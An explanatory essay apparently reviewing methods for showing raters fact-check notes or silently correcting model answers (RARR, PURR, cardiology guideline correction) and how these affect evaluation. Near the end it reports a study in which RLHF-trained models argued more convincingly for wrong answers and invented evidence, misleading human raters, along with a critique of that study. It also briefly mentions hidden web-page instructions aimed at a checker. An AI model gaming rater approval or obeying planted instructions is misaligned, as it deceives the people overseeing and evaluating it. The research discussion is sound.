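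On TruthfulQA, accuracy on the wrongly accepted answers rose by only 0.075 for Llama and 0.048 for Tulu, and not at all for OLMo2. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why these results differ from those on MMLU, so the explanations here are interpretation.

Claude may believe some of the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA collects, but if it is like other large models, that doesn't account for much of the difference. Those models did about as well on TruthfulQA as on MMLU. DeepSeek-V3 answered 83% of the questions correctly on both, and Grok-4 got 78% on TruthfulQA and 72% on MMLU.

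The raters' own beliefs may matter more. They had accepted these wrong answers after reasoning about them, so they may well have believed the misconceptions. A short note has to overcome that belief with only an objection and no evidence. But on an obscure MMLU question, a rater may accept an answer without a strong opinion and drop it as soon as a note casts doubt on it.

The justifications may also contain fewer plainly false statements. Suppose an answer claims that reading in dim light permanently damages your eyes, because dim light makes them work harder and can cause strain and headaches. The facts about strain are roughly right, and only the inference from strain to permanent damage is wrong. Tulu's instructions call for reasoning steps, but an 8-billion-parameter model could easily list the facts and miss that inference.

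Tulu's rewriting probably explains part of the difference too. On TruthfulQA, the three purely stylistic rewrites lowered accuracy on wrongly accepted answers in eight of nine cases. Their average effect roughly estimates what Tulu's rewriting does without notes. Subtracting that average from the oracle-rephrase results leaves gains of 0.14, 0.21 and 0.12 on MMLU for Llama, Tulu and OLMo2, and 0.07, 0.09 and 0.03 on TruthfulQA. By this estimate, the notes helped on TruthfulQA for all three models, but rewriting cancelled some of the benefit. The TruthfulQA gains are still smaller than those on MMLU, so rewriting can't explain all of the difference.

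### Whether outside information explains the gains

Zhu and colleagues conclude that "external verification is necessary for factual QA tasks". Their results support a weaker claim. Balanced verifiability doesn't rise when raters just become more suspicious of every answer, so they must have learned something from the notes about which answers were wrong, and Claude is the obvious source of that information.

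But "necessary" is too strong. Oracle-rephrase differs from the unsuccessful rewrites in at least three ways, any of which could have contributed to the gains: a stronger model judges the claims, it checks them one by one, and the objections appear as explicit notes. A better test would have Tulu judge the claims itself and keep everything else the same. If the gains disappeared, Claude's knowledge would clearly be responsible for them, but if half remained, the format would explain much of the improvement.

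Zhu and colleagues also use "external" broadly, for any information that wasn't in the original justification, including alternative answers sampled from the same model. Claude's verdicts are external to Tulu, but not in the way a statute or an encyclopedia is. The experiment shows that a weak model's answers become easier to judge when a strong model comments on them, which is less surprising than the conclusion suggests.

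It also doesn't show that the raters verified anything, since copying a verdict earns the same score as checking the answer. The notes make copying easy. The extraction prompt covers inferences as well as facts, so one of the claims may be the conclusion itself, such as "the correct option is B", and a rater can then reject the answer just by agreeing with the note.

Raters would probably have scored higher by copying Claude's own answers than by using the notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a stronger model than DeepSeek-V3, so it could presumably answer well over 80% of the MMLU questions, while the best score with the notes was 0.723. Some useful information must have been lost between Claude and the rater. Small errors at each step are enough to cause this. If Tulu extracts the decisive false claim, Claude rejects it, Tulu writes a clear note and the rater acts on it, each 90% of the time, the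 whole process succeeds only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. Asking Claude directly whether the answer is right would avoid most of these losses and would need one request instead of one per claim.

### How the raters and questions limit the result

All of the raters were models, and the human study that Zhu and colleagues use to justify this covered only mathematics. The raters had to answer "yes" or "no" without first writing out any reasoning. That may exaggerate the effect of the notes, because a bracketed objection is easy to act on when the rater has no chance to weigh it. On the other hand, the rating prompt presents the rewritten text as the response and doesn't explain where the notes came from. Raters might take the notes more seriously if they were told that an independent checker wrote them.

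One of the raters, Claude Haiku 4.5, comes from the same company and model family as the oracle, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Haiku may be more likely to agree with the oracle, or may make the same mistakes and so miss a wrong verdict. Zhu and colleagues report only the average over the three raters for this experiment. If the other two raters showed no gain, Haiku's gain would have to be about 0.26 to produce Llama's average gain of 0.086 on MMLU, which is hard to believe. OLMo2's gain of 0.026 on TruthfulQA would require only 0.08 from Haiku, so one unusual rater could account for it.

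The questions were multiple choice, which makes the oracle's job easier. Claude can work out which option is right and then look for the error in the justification. A rater who sees a note against option B also has only a few other options to consider. For an open question, such as where Parliament sat before 1927, the checker has to know or find the fact, and a note that only says "this is wrong" gives the rater little help in finding the right answer.

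MMLU has been public since 2020 and TruthfulQA since 2021, so Claude may have learned some of the questions and answers in training, which could make it unusually good at judging those answers. A developer's real questions are often about recent events, local matters or private documents, where a model's memory is much less reliable. Zhu and colleagues say that medical and legal questions may need different methods, and that settings without reliable ground truth are an open problem.

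### Notes that quote a document

A version of oracle-rephrase that used documents would retrieve evidence for each claim and put a quotation and a link in the note. In another invented example, the note about Sydney could read:

> Parliament therefore met in Sydney until Canberra was ready (NOTE: Constitution, section 125: "The Parliament shall sit at Melbourne until it meet at the seat of Government." Link to the full text).

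The question already mentions that Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, so the quotation is enough to settle it. The rater doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the note, because they can see that the passage is about the right parliament and follow the link if they doubt that the quotation is real.

Quotations could also help with correct answers. Oracle-rephrase leaves correct claims unmarked, so a rater can't distinguish a claim that Claude approved from one that Tulu never extracted. A short quotation after each important claim would give the rater a reason to accept a correct answer as well as to reject a wrong one. Quotations would lengthen the text, so the developer would probably want to limit them to claims that the answer depends on.

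The program should copy quotations from the document instead of letting a model write them. A text search can confirm that the quoted words appear on the linked page, which rules out invented quotations but not misleading ones.

The checker's instructions would have to change as well. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a prompt that restricts the checker to the passages it receives. The checker may call a claim supported only if those passages establish the whole claim, and it must label partial evidence "not enough information". If sources conflict, it has to report the conflict, and it can't count copies of one passage as extra evidence against a passage that disagrees. For a claim about what somebody said, it must check the speaker, the statement and the time separately.

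The same prompt tells the checker to treat the passages as untrusted and to ignore any instructions in them, because a web page could contain a hidden sentence telling the checker to approve a claim. An oracle working from memory doesn't face this risk, but web search provides evidence that raters can read.

*ClaimCheck* (2025), a fact-checking system built on small models and web search, takes a similar approach. Its prompt tells the model to use only the evidence it has recorded, link every web source it cites, and state what is missing when the evidence is insufficient. But the prompt also allows "commonsense knowledge", so the model can still rely on memory to some extent.

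A fair comparison with oracle-rephrase would keep the questions, answers and rewriting the same and change only the notes. Some raters would see only the verdict, some only the quotation, and some both. A few of the verdicts and quotations would be deliberately wrong or irrelevant. None of the recent systems described here comes with such a test.

### Similar systems in use

Google has offered something close to visible fact-check notes in its Gemini chatbot. According to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a user can ask for a check after reading a response, and Google Search then looks for matching content. Gemini highlights a statement in green if the search finds content that is likely to be similar, and in orange if it finds content that is likely to be different or finds nothing relevant. Clicking a highlighted statement shows what the search found,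 with a link if one is available.

Using orange for both a contradiction and a lack of evidence is a poor choice for raters, since a false statement and an obscure true one look the same until someone clicks. Oracle-rephrase handles this better because it words the two notes differently. A later version of the help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, no longer includes the instructions for double-checking.

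*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a prototype that shows more clearly why it rejects a claim. It checks claims about data, such as how often one event follows another in a log, rather than answers to general factual questions. A second model marks each claim as correct or incorrect and records any conflicting value. The interface colours incorrect claims red, and hovering over one opens the underlying analysis with the conflicting value also in red. The same design would suit documents, with the decisive sentence highlighted instead of a number.

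*PageGuide* (2026) tests part of this idea with people, using a browser extension that highlights the evidence for a model's answer on the web page. On tasks that involved finding information, users' accuracy in verifying answers rose from 53% to 62%. The gain is encouraging because the highlighting gives users evidence to read rather than a verdict they could copy, but they still misjudged more than a third of the cases.

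Putting the quotation inside the note is probably better than giving only a link. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people often ignored links to outside sources but engaged more with evidence shown inside the interface, for example in a drop-down panel. It also mentions an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. The model raters in Zhu and colleagues' experiment mostly avoided that side effect, but human raters might not.

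The largest real-world test of visible notes comes from Community Notes on the social media site X. Contributors write short notes with sources on posts that may be misleading, and other users rate the notes. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a program that searched the web and X for evidence and wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. The program wrote nothing when it didn't find enough evidence.

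Li and Bakker compared these notes with 1,332 human-written ones on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 users. Among politically moderate raters, the program's notes scored about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Raters more often said they had neutral language and good sources. But X published only 13% of the program's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. The program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes collect fewer ratings.

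The users rated the notes for helpfulness, not accuracy, and the notes were about posts instead of a model's answers. The results therefore don't show whether such notes would help a rater catch a wrong answer. They do suggest that a program can find sources and write notes that many people consider fair, even on contentious subjects.

Unlike oracle-rephrase, Community Notes also has people review a program's notes before readers see them. Since February 2026, X has had its model Grok draft some notes, and contributors improve the drafts through ratings and written suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. A developer could similarly ask a few specialists to review fact-check notes before showing them to a larger group of raters. That would be expensive for every answer, but it may be worthwhile for a fixed set of test questions that the developer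 reuses.

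## Correcting the answer's text to match the source

Other methods silently correct a false claim rather than adding notes to it, until a source supports the text. A rater then can't see what the model originally wrote, but can use the evidence these methods collect.

### How RARR edits an answer

Much of the later work builds on RARR, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, designed it to work on text from any model, after the model has finished writing. PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, writes the questions and the edits, guided by a few examples in its prompt. The method has five steps:

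1. **Write questions.** PaLM writes questions about everything in the text that needs checking. It does this three times, and the program pools the results.
2. **Search.** For each question, the program takes five web pages from Google Search, cuts them into four-sentence passages and keeps the most relevant one.
3. **Test for disagreement.** PaLM writes down how the text would answer the question and how the passage would answer it, then decides whether the two agree.
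4. **Edit.** If they disagree, PaLM picks out the words that need to change and rewrites the text with as few changes as possible. The program rejects very large edits.
5. **Attach a report.** The program chooses up to five passages that together best cover the questions. These form the attribution report.

The third and fourth steps handle one passage at a time, so each edit starts from the text that the last one produced.

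One example in the prompt is the claim that the nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. The search finds an article that gives the average as about two hours, and the edit changes only that figure. For the Sydney answer, PaLM might generate a question about where the Australian Parliament sat before 1927, retrieve a passage naming Melbourne, and replace "Sydney" with "Melbourne".

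The test for disagreement prevents needless edits. When Gao and colleagues removed it, PaLM edited the text to fit every passage. In one text about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef, PaLM changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water". The passage it used was about ships' ballast water spreading marine species in general and didn't support the change.

### Scoring attribution and preservation

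An editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the whole answer with a web page, because the page supports itself. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the original answer the edit preserves.

Attribution, *A*, is the share of sentences in the edited text that the report fully supports, as judged by people. Preservation, *P*, combines a human judgment with a count of changed characters:

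*P* = *I* × max(1 − *d*/*n*, 0)

Here *I* is 1 if the edit completely preserves the original intent and 0 otherwise. The number *d* counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the edited text, and *n* is the original's length in characters. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1_AP = 2*AP* / (*A* + *P*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a high score can't make up for a very low one.

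Suppose the Sydney answer has four sentences and 200 characters. Replacing "Sydney" with "Melbourne" once takes eight single-character edits, so *P* is 1 − 8/200, or 0.96, if the intent survives. If the report supports three of the four sentences, *A* is 0.75 and the combined score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.96 / (0.75 + 0.96), or 0.84. Another editor might delete everything except one supported sentence of 50 characters. The edited answer would have an attribution score of 1, but a preservation score of at most 0.25 and a combined score of at most 0.40. If people judged that the deletion changed the intent, the combined score would be 0.

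"Intent" is a loose standard. In one example, RARR changed the year an Indian government commission submitted its report from 2016 to 2015, and the edit received a full preservation score. The change from Sydney to Melbourne would probably pass too, even though it corrects a wrong answer. So even when the preservation score is high, a rater may not be seeing the model's own answer.

Attribution doesn't guarantee that the source is right, and the combined score can even be higher with an outdated source. One text claimed that California produces the most peaches of any American state. A search for the sentence itself found an article that supported it. A search for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina, but this led to a lower combined score because the text then needed an edit.

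### RARR compared with EFEC

EFEC (Thorne and Vlachos, 2021) is a smaller model trained on Wikipedia-based examples to correct text. Gao and colleagues gave it the same evidence as RARR and had people rate the results on three collections of 150 model-written texts: answers to Natural Questions, chains of reasoning for yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA), and replies in conversations (QReCC). The last column, calculated from the published attribution scores, shows what a program would score if it attached the evidence and edited nothing.

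| Texts | Editor | Attribution | Intent preserved | *P* | F1_AP | F1_AP with no edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 17.1 | 52.3 |
| Natural Questions | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% | 83.1% | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 7.1 | 39.4 |
| StrategyQA | RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% | 84.6% | 45.9 | 39.4 |
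| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% | 23.7% | 31.9 | 23.3 |
| QReCC | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% | 41.5 | 23.3 |

On Natural Questions, EFEC raised attribution by 12.9 points, compared with 8.0 for RARR, but EFEC preserved the original intent in just 16.0% of cases. It often reduced a passage to one sentence, probably because it had been trained on single sentences. From the text about the Indian commission, it kept only the statement that the commission was created in 2014. This removed the wrong year but also the name of the judge who led the commission. Gao and colleagues note that EFEC wasn't designed for this task, so the comparison mainly shows why attribution alone is a poor target.

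RARR tends to leave a claim alone when it can't find evidence for it, so its high preservation scores make it look more effective than it is. On Natural Questions it beat a program that edits nothing by less than five points, and more than half of the sentences still lacked full support after editing. The researchers did much better when they edited 30 of the texts by hand, reaching full attribution while preserving 88%, for a combined score of 93.6.

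Gao and colleagues also tested whether the edits made answers more accurate. They had PaLM extract a short answer from each text before and after editing. Accuracy rose by roughly 5% on Natural Questions, but on StrategyQA it fell for every editor, by up to 2.6%.

Two of RARR's mistakes show how an edit can make a text worse. One text correctly stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. The search found a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV but kept the original dates. Another text said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. An editor could make the same kind of mistake with the Sydney answer by fixing the sentence about Parliament but leaving "The answer is Sydney" at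 the end.

### Learning to undo artificial errors

RARR took about 40 seconds per edit and needed dozens of specialised processors. In *PURR*, Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023) wanted a small model that could do the same job, but they lacked a large collection of false texts paired with corrections, so they made one. Starting from about 6,000 questions, they searched the web and had GPT-3.5 summarise the relevant passages. GPT-3.5 then added errors to each summary, such as wrong dates, swapped names and altered roles, and the original summary served as the correction. In one summary, the new head coach of the Detroit Lions became an assistant coach and his 23 years in the league became 19.

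The small model received each damaged summary with four passages and learned to restore the original. Some of the passages were irrelevant, which taught it to ignore bad search results. Creating the training data cost about $250, and the finished editor, PURR, took about two seconds per edit.

On answers to Natural Questions, PURR raised an automatic attribution score from 44.8 to 59.8 and preserved 91.0% of the text, for a combined score of 72.2, compared with 67.2 for RARR and 48.5 for EFEC. These scores aren't comparable with the human ratings in the table because they leave out the judgment of intent. Leaving it out raises EFEC's score from 17.1 to 48.5. PURR learned from artificial errors and still improved real model answers, so the training method worked.

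Chen, Pasupat and colleagues also examined 20 answers that still had little support after editing. In seven, the questions had missed part of the text, and in nine, the search hadn't found the best evidence. Only one failure was caused mainly by the editing. The original text in that case credited James Marion Sims with the first caesarean section, in the United States in 1846. The evidence mentioned an operation in 1610, and PURR changed the text to say that Sims, a nineteenth-century surgeon, performed the first one in the UK in 1610. The automatic attribution score still rose from 0.00 to 0.20.

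### Explaining errors and splitting the answer

RARR, PURR and EFEC all use models that are now old, and a current model would write better edits. Later, *RE-EX* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) added a step between finding evidence and editing, in which the model explains each error. For example, it might explain that the United States has 93 operating nuclear reactors, not the 94 stated in the text.

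They tested this on 157 texts in which people had labelled each fact as true or false. With GPT-3.5 as the editor, RE-EX corrected 52.2% of the false facts, compared with 36.9% for RARR and 25.4% for RE-EX without the explanations. With GPT-4, the explanations helped much less, raising the figure from 45.2% to 50.2%. Even these modest rates may be too high, because the researchers acknowledge that deleting or negating a false statement can count as correcting it. A rater might find the explanations more useful than the corrected text, since each one gives the false statement and the fact that should replace it.

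The 2025 decompose-and-revise method from Yan and colleagues also edits facts that conflict with the evidence from its separate searches, and it groups that evidence by sentence. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it averaged 0.676 across five question sets, compared with 0.485 for RARR. This score combines the coverage and precision of the evidence but excludes preservation, so it can't be compared with F1_AP.

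Most of the method's lead over RARR comes from better evidence rather than better editing. On Natural Questions, editing raised the method's coverage by only 0.016 and lowered its precision by 0.005. Editing raised RARR's coverage by 0.048, though from a lower starting point.

Yan and colleagues also report rates of "abnormal" editing, from 20% for Llama3 70B to 43.75% for GPT-3.5-turbo. These percentages probably refer to test results that got worse after editing, not to individual bad edits, because they mark abnormal editing in a table of average scores before and after the edits.

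### Deleting, replacing or rewriting unsupported claims

An editor can delete or replace an unsupported claim instead of rewriting it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three repairs on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged as containing unsupported content. The first deletes each unsupported claim, the second tries to replace it with a sentence from the source, and the third tries to rewrite it. A replacement or rewrite has to pass a further check for unsupported names, dates and numbers. If a rewrite fails, the program tries a replacement, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim.

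One answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the 15 years but not the date. Deletion removed both facts, while the other two repairs kept the 15 years and dropped the date.

Three models then judged whether each answer still contained unsupported content. Some figures in the table are calculated from published differences and subgroup results.

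| | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Judged faulty by Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged faulty by Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged faulty by Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion leaving the fewest faulty answers. This is partly inevitable, since a shorter answer contains fewer statements for a judge to fault. The judges disagreed widely about how much the repairs helped, with deletion cutting the share of faulty answers by 39 points according to Qwen but by only 4 according to Gemma. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.072 to 0.481.

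Human annotations show that the judges were far too strict. Of the original answers that people marked as clean, Qwen rated only 25.6% clean, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. The judges' ranking of the repairs is therefore more believable than any of their percentages.

The program also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that people had marked as clean, because the model that checked the claims flagged far too many. About 60% of the flagged claims that the researchers could compare with the annotations didn't overlap with anything people had marked as unsupported.

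Keeping more text isn't always better, either. In one restaurant review, the program replaced an unsupported claim about the classy atmosphere with a sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The source supported the new sentence, which counted toward the text-kept measure, but the answer no longer described the atmosphere. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't have people judge the quality of the repaired answers, so they don't recommend any of the three.

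### When a correction turns a true claim false

When a checker wrongly flags a true claim, an editor that acts on the flag replaces the claim with a false one. This does more harm than showing a rater a mistaken note, which the rater might dismiss.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) followed individual claims through this process in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini checked the claims against European clinical guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini refuted, for up to three rounds. They tested four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, producing 1,920 final answers.

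The researchers examined every claim that the first check had refuted, grouping repeats of the same claim. A clinician confirmed that 59 of the distinct claims were false. Another 75 agreed with the guidelines, so the checker had wrongly refuted them. The remaining 26 matched another source or a different version of the guidelines.

| Outcome | 59 false claims | 75 wrongly refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
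| Ended correct | 38 | 18 |
| Ended weaker or narrower | 8 | 17 |
| Correction introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs | 2 | 5 |

Correction fixed 38 of the 59 false claims (64%) but turned 15 true claims into errors, or one for every two or three it fixed. It weakened another 17 true claims. Weakening a claim is safer than making it wrong, but a patient or doctor may lose a useful detail.

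The value of this trade depends on how many claims were false to begin with. In the earlier example, an answer has nine true claims and one false one, and the checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. Suppose the editor fixes 64% of the false claims it receives and makes 20% of the true ones false (15 of 75). On average, it removes 0.58 errors (0.9 × 0.64) and adds 0.09 (9 × 0.05 × 0.20). The average number of errors in the answer falls from one to about 0.51, and nearly a fifth of the remaining errors are new.

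When fewer claims are false, the editor has fewer errors to correct and more true claims that it could make false. At these rates, it would introduce more errors than it corrected if fewer than about one claim in 60 were false. Developers should therefore be more reluctant to edit the answers of a very accurate model.

Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, and that correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%). But the 1.7% covers only claims that the checker still refuted at the end. A clinician also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong, or roughly one for every four answers. The estimate is uncertain (95 to 963), but even the low end is nearly twice the 49 errors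 found among the refuted claims.

Editing a claim only when a second model also refutes it could prevent some of the harm. With GPT-5.4 as the second model, the program would have avoided 45.5% of the harmful corrections and still edited 82.4% of the false claims that the first checker flagged.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) recommends counting corrections and regressions separately. A single score for the final text would hide how many true claims an editor had made false.

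### What the attribution report gives a rater

An attribution report can help a rater catch a bad edit. If the edited text says that *In the Heat of the Night* aired on MeTV from 1988 to 1992, and the report contains only a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, the rater may notice that the page doesn't support the dates. A rater who sees only the edited text has no reason to suspect this sentence more than any other, and can't know that the model originally wrote NBC.

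The report also helps a rater see which claims have no support. Gao and colleagues warn that readers may assume the evidence supports the entire revised text when it supports only part of it, and recommend marking the unsupported parts. This matters a great deal on Natural Questions, where fewer than half of the sentences have full support. Matching passages to sentences is optional in RARR's report, but Yan and colleagues' method always groups the evidence by sentence, so the rater doesn't have to search through five passages for the relevant one.

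None of these experiments measured whether raters judge answers more accurately with a report than without one. Gao and colleagues' raters judged support and intent, which are easier to assess once someone has collected the evidence. A rater who has to decide whether an answer is correct may not read the report, or may assume from its presence that someone has checked everything.

Even a good report doesn't show what the editor changed. It gives evidence for the new wording, so a rater can't tell whether "Melbourne" came from the model or the editor. Masimov and colleagues' program keeps a fuller record, with a verdict, a cited passage and a one-line reason for each claim, and the developer can trace every rewrite back to the claims that prompted it. Such a record is especially useful for small changes. About two-thirds of the confirmed false claims in the cardiology answers involved a wrong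 numerical threshold or the wrong strength or logic of a recommendation. In a finished answer, a threshold that the editor has wrongly changed looks like a correct one. If the rater can see the old number, the new number and the line from the guideline together, they can check the editor's work as well as the model's.

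## The trade-off between faithful and persuasive rewriting

Ideally, a rewritten answer would keep the model's errors visible, agree with the source and read convincingly. It can't do all three when the original answer is wrong, because text that shows the original claim, the correction and the source together is awkward to read.

### One wrong answer in four versions

The invented answer about the Australian Parliament shows how these aims conflict. The versions in the table all open with the answer's three true claims and differ only in their endings.

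| Version | Ending |
|---|---|
| Polished | Since the capital had to be in New South Wales, Parliament naturally sat in Sydney until Canberra was ready. The answer is Sydney. |
| Hedged | Parliament therefore probably met in Sydney until Canberra was ready, although this is uncertain. The answer is Sydney. |
| Silently corrected | Parliament nevertheless met in Melbourne until Canberra was ready. The answer is Melbourne. |
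| Annotated | Parliament therefore met in Sydney until Canberra was ready (NOTE: section 125 of the constitution required it to sit in Melbourne until then). The answer is Sydney. |

A rater who reads the polished version learns only that the model answered Sydney. The rewriter had no new information about Parliament, so the better wording isn't evidence that the answer is right. A rater may still take it as evidence, although the measured effects of such rewrites on factual questions were small and mixed.

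How much a rater can learn from the hedged version depends on which answers the rewriter hedges. If it hedges all of them, "probably" doesn't help the rater tell correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose instead that the model is right 70% of the time and the rewriter hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its correct ones. A hedged answer is then wrong with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or 56%, compared with 30% for an answer picked at random. This helps only a rater who knows how often the rewriter hedges correct and wrong answers, and it doesn't point the rater to Melbourne.

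From the silently corrected version, the rater can correctly conclude that Parliament met in Melbourne, but they can't conclude anything about the original answer. If they assume the model wrote this text, they will wrongly believe that the model knew the answer. This can happen even when the rewrite has a high preservation score.

The annotated version shows the rater that the model answered Sydney and that a checker found a conflict with the constitution. If the checker puts notes on 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones, an answer with a note is wrong with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or 89%. The rater can also look up section 125 to settle the question. A reader would find the text irritating because the note interrupts the argument and the last sentence contradicts the note, but this conflict is the most useful part of the text for a rater.

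### True statements before a false conclusion

Some rewriters may change the justification but have to keep the final answer. If such a program silently corrects the justification, the Sydney answer might end like this:

> Parliament met in Melbourne until Canberra was ready. The answer is Sydney.

An attentive rater will notice the contradiction and reject the answer, but will probably misunderstand the mistake. The original answer followed consistently from a false premise, whereas the rewritten one looks as if the model had the correct information about Melbourne and then wrote down the wrong city. A developer trying to fix the model might therefore work on its reasoning instead of correcting its knowledge.

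The harder case is a correction that leaves no contradiction. Suppose the program replaces the false sentence with a related one that the source supports:

> New South Wales was the oldest of the colonies that federated in 1901, and Sydney was its capital. The constitution required the national capital to be in New South Wales. The parliament of New South Wales already met in Sydney. The answer is Sydney.

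Every statement before the conclusion is now true, and the share of sentences in the justification that a source supports has risen from two thirds to 100%. A rater who checks the claims one at a time will find nothing wrong and may trust the answer more than before, because the edit removed the only sentence the rater could have looked up and refuted. The remaining mistake is in the step from the state parliament to the federal one, which the rater doesn't test by checking each claim separately.

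A rewriter can avoid this by treating the final answer as another claim and checking whether the corrected justification, if true, would establish it. Here it wouldn't, because the location of a state parliament doesn't determine where the federal one sat, so the rewriter should put a note on the final answer. Leaving the false sentence in place with a note beside it would be simpler and would preserve the model's actual mistake.

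### A reader and a rater need different texts

Someone who asks where Parliament met wants the best available answer, preferably with a source, and cares little whether "Melbourne" came from the model or an editor. For this reader, the silently corrected version is better than the polished or hedged one, and easier to read than the annotated one.

A rater who is scoring the original model needs to know that it answered Sydney. Silent correction hides this, and the effect on an evaluation can be large. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly, *e* the share of its wrong answers that the editor corrects, and *d* the share of its correct answers that the editor makes wrong. The share of edited answers that are correct is

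*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

Suppose the editor corrects 80% of wrong answers and introduces errors into 2% of correct ones. If one model is right 70% of the time and another 85%, their edited answers will be right 92.6% and 95.3% of the time, respectively. Even raters who judged every edited answer correctly would find a gap of only 2.7 points between the models, compared with 15 points before editing.

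A developer who knew *e* and *d* exactly could calculate the original accuracy from the measured share. But the calculation multiplies any error in that share by 1 / (1 − *d* − *e*), or about 5.6, so a sampling error of one point in the ratings would put the estimate off by more than five points.

The 92.6% figure is a valid score for the answers customers receive from the model and editor together, but not for the model alone. Silent correction would also spoil the ratings as a training signal, because the rater would see and approve "Melbourne" whether the model's draft said "Sydney" or "Melbourne".

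The program can use the same check to produce and store two texts, a corrected answer for the reader and the original answer with notes for the rater. Producing both takes little more work than producing one, because most of the work is finding the error and the evidence.

### When training rewards approval

Training a rewriter on raters' approval would probably push it towards the polished version, because notes and hedges give raters reasons to disapprove. The best-known experiment on this danger tested models that write their own answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, and compared each model before and after training.

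In the question-answering part, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two rewards. The general reward came from a model that predicted which chatbot responses people prefer, and the task-specific one from a model that predicted whether people would believe an argument about a story. Afterwards, 35 people experienced in reading and question answering judged the answers to 250 questions. They could read the story, but it was about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) and they had only three minutes. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

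| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose, but correctness barely improved. After training with the task-specific reward, the human raters were wrong more than half the time. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. After training, it argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

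When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only true correctness, the question-answering model's explanations were unconvincing and often left raters unsure. In the programming task, however, raters became more confident and better calibrated, perhaps because they could run a correct program without needing an explanation.

### Problems with the experiment

These figures no longer support a strong claim about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off after about 480 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna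 and colleagues repeated the original training, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

They then ran the training with the full stories and a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward while becoming less accurate. In another run, they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the harmful pattern still didn't return. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore also have made a difference, although they blame the original effect entirely on the missing information. They tested only the general reward and didn't repeat the human ratings.

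*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, was published with a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long articles either. They also say many companies without the computing power of the largest laboratories have to shorten their training texts.

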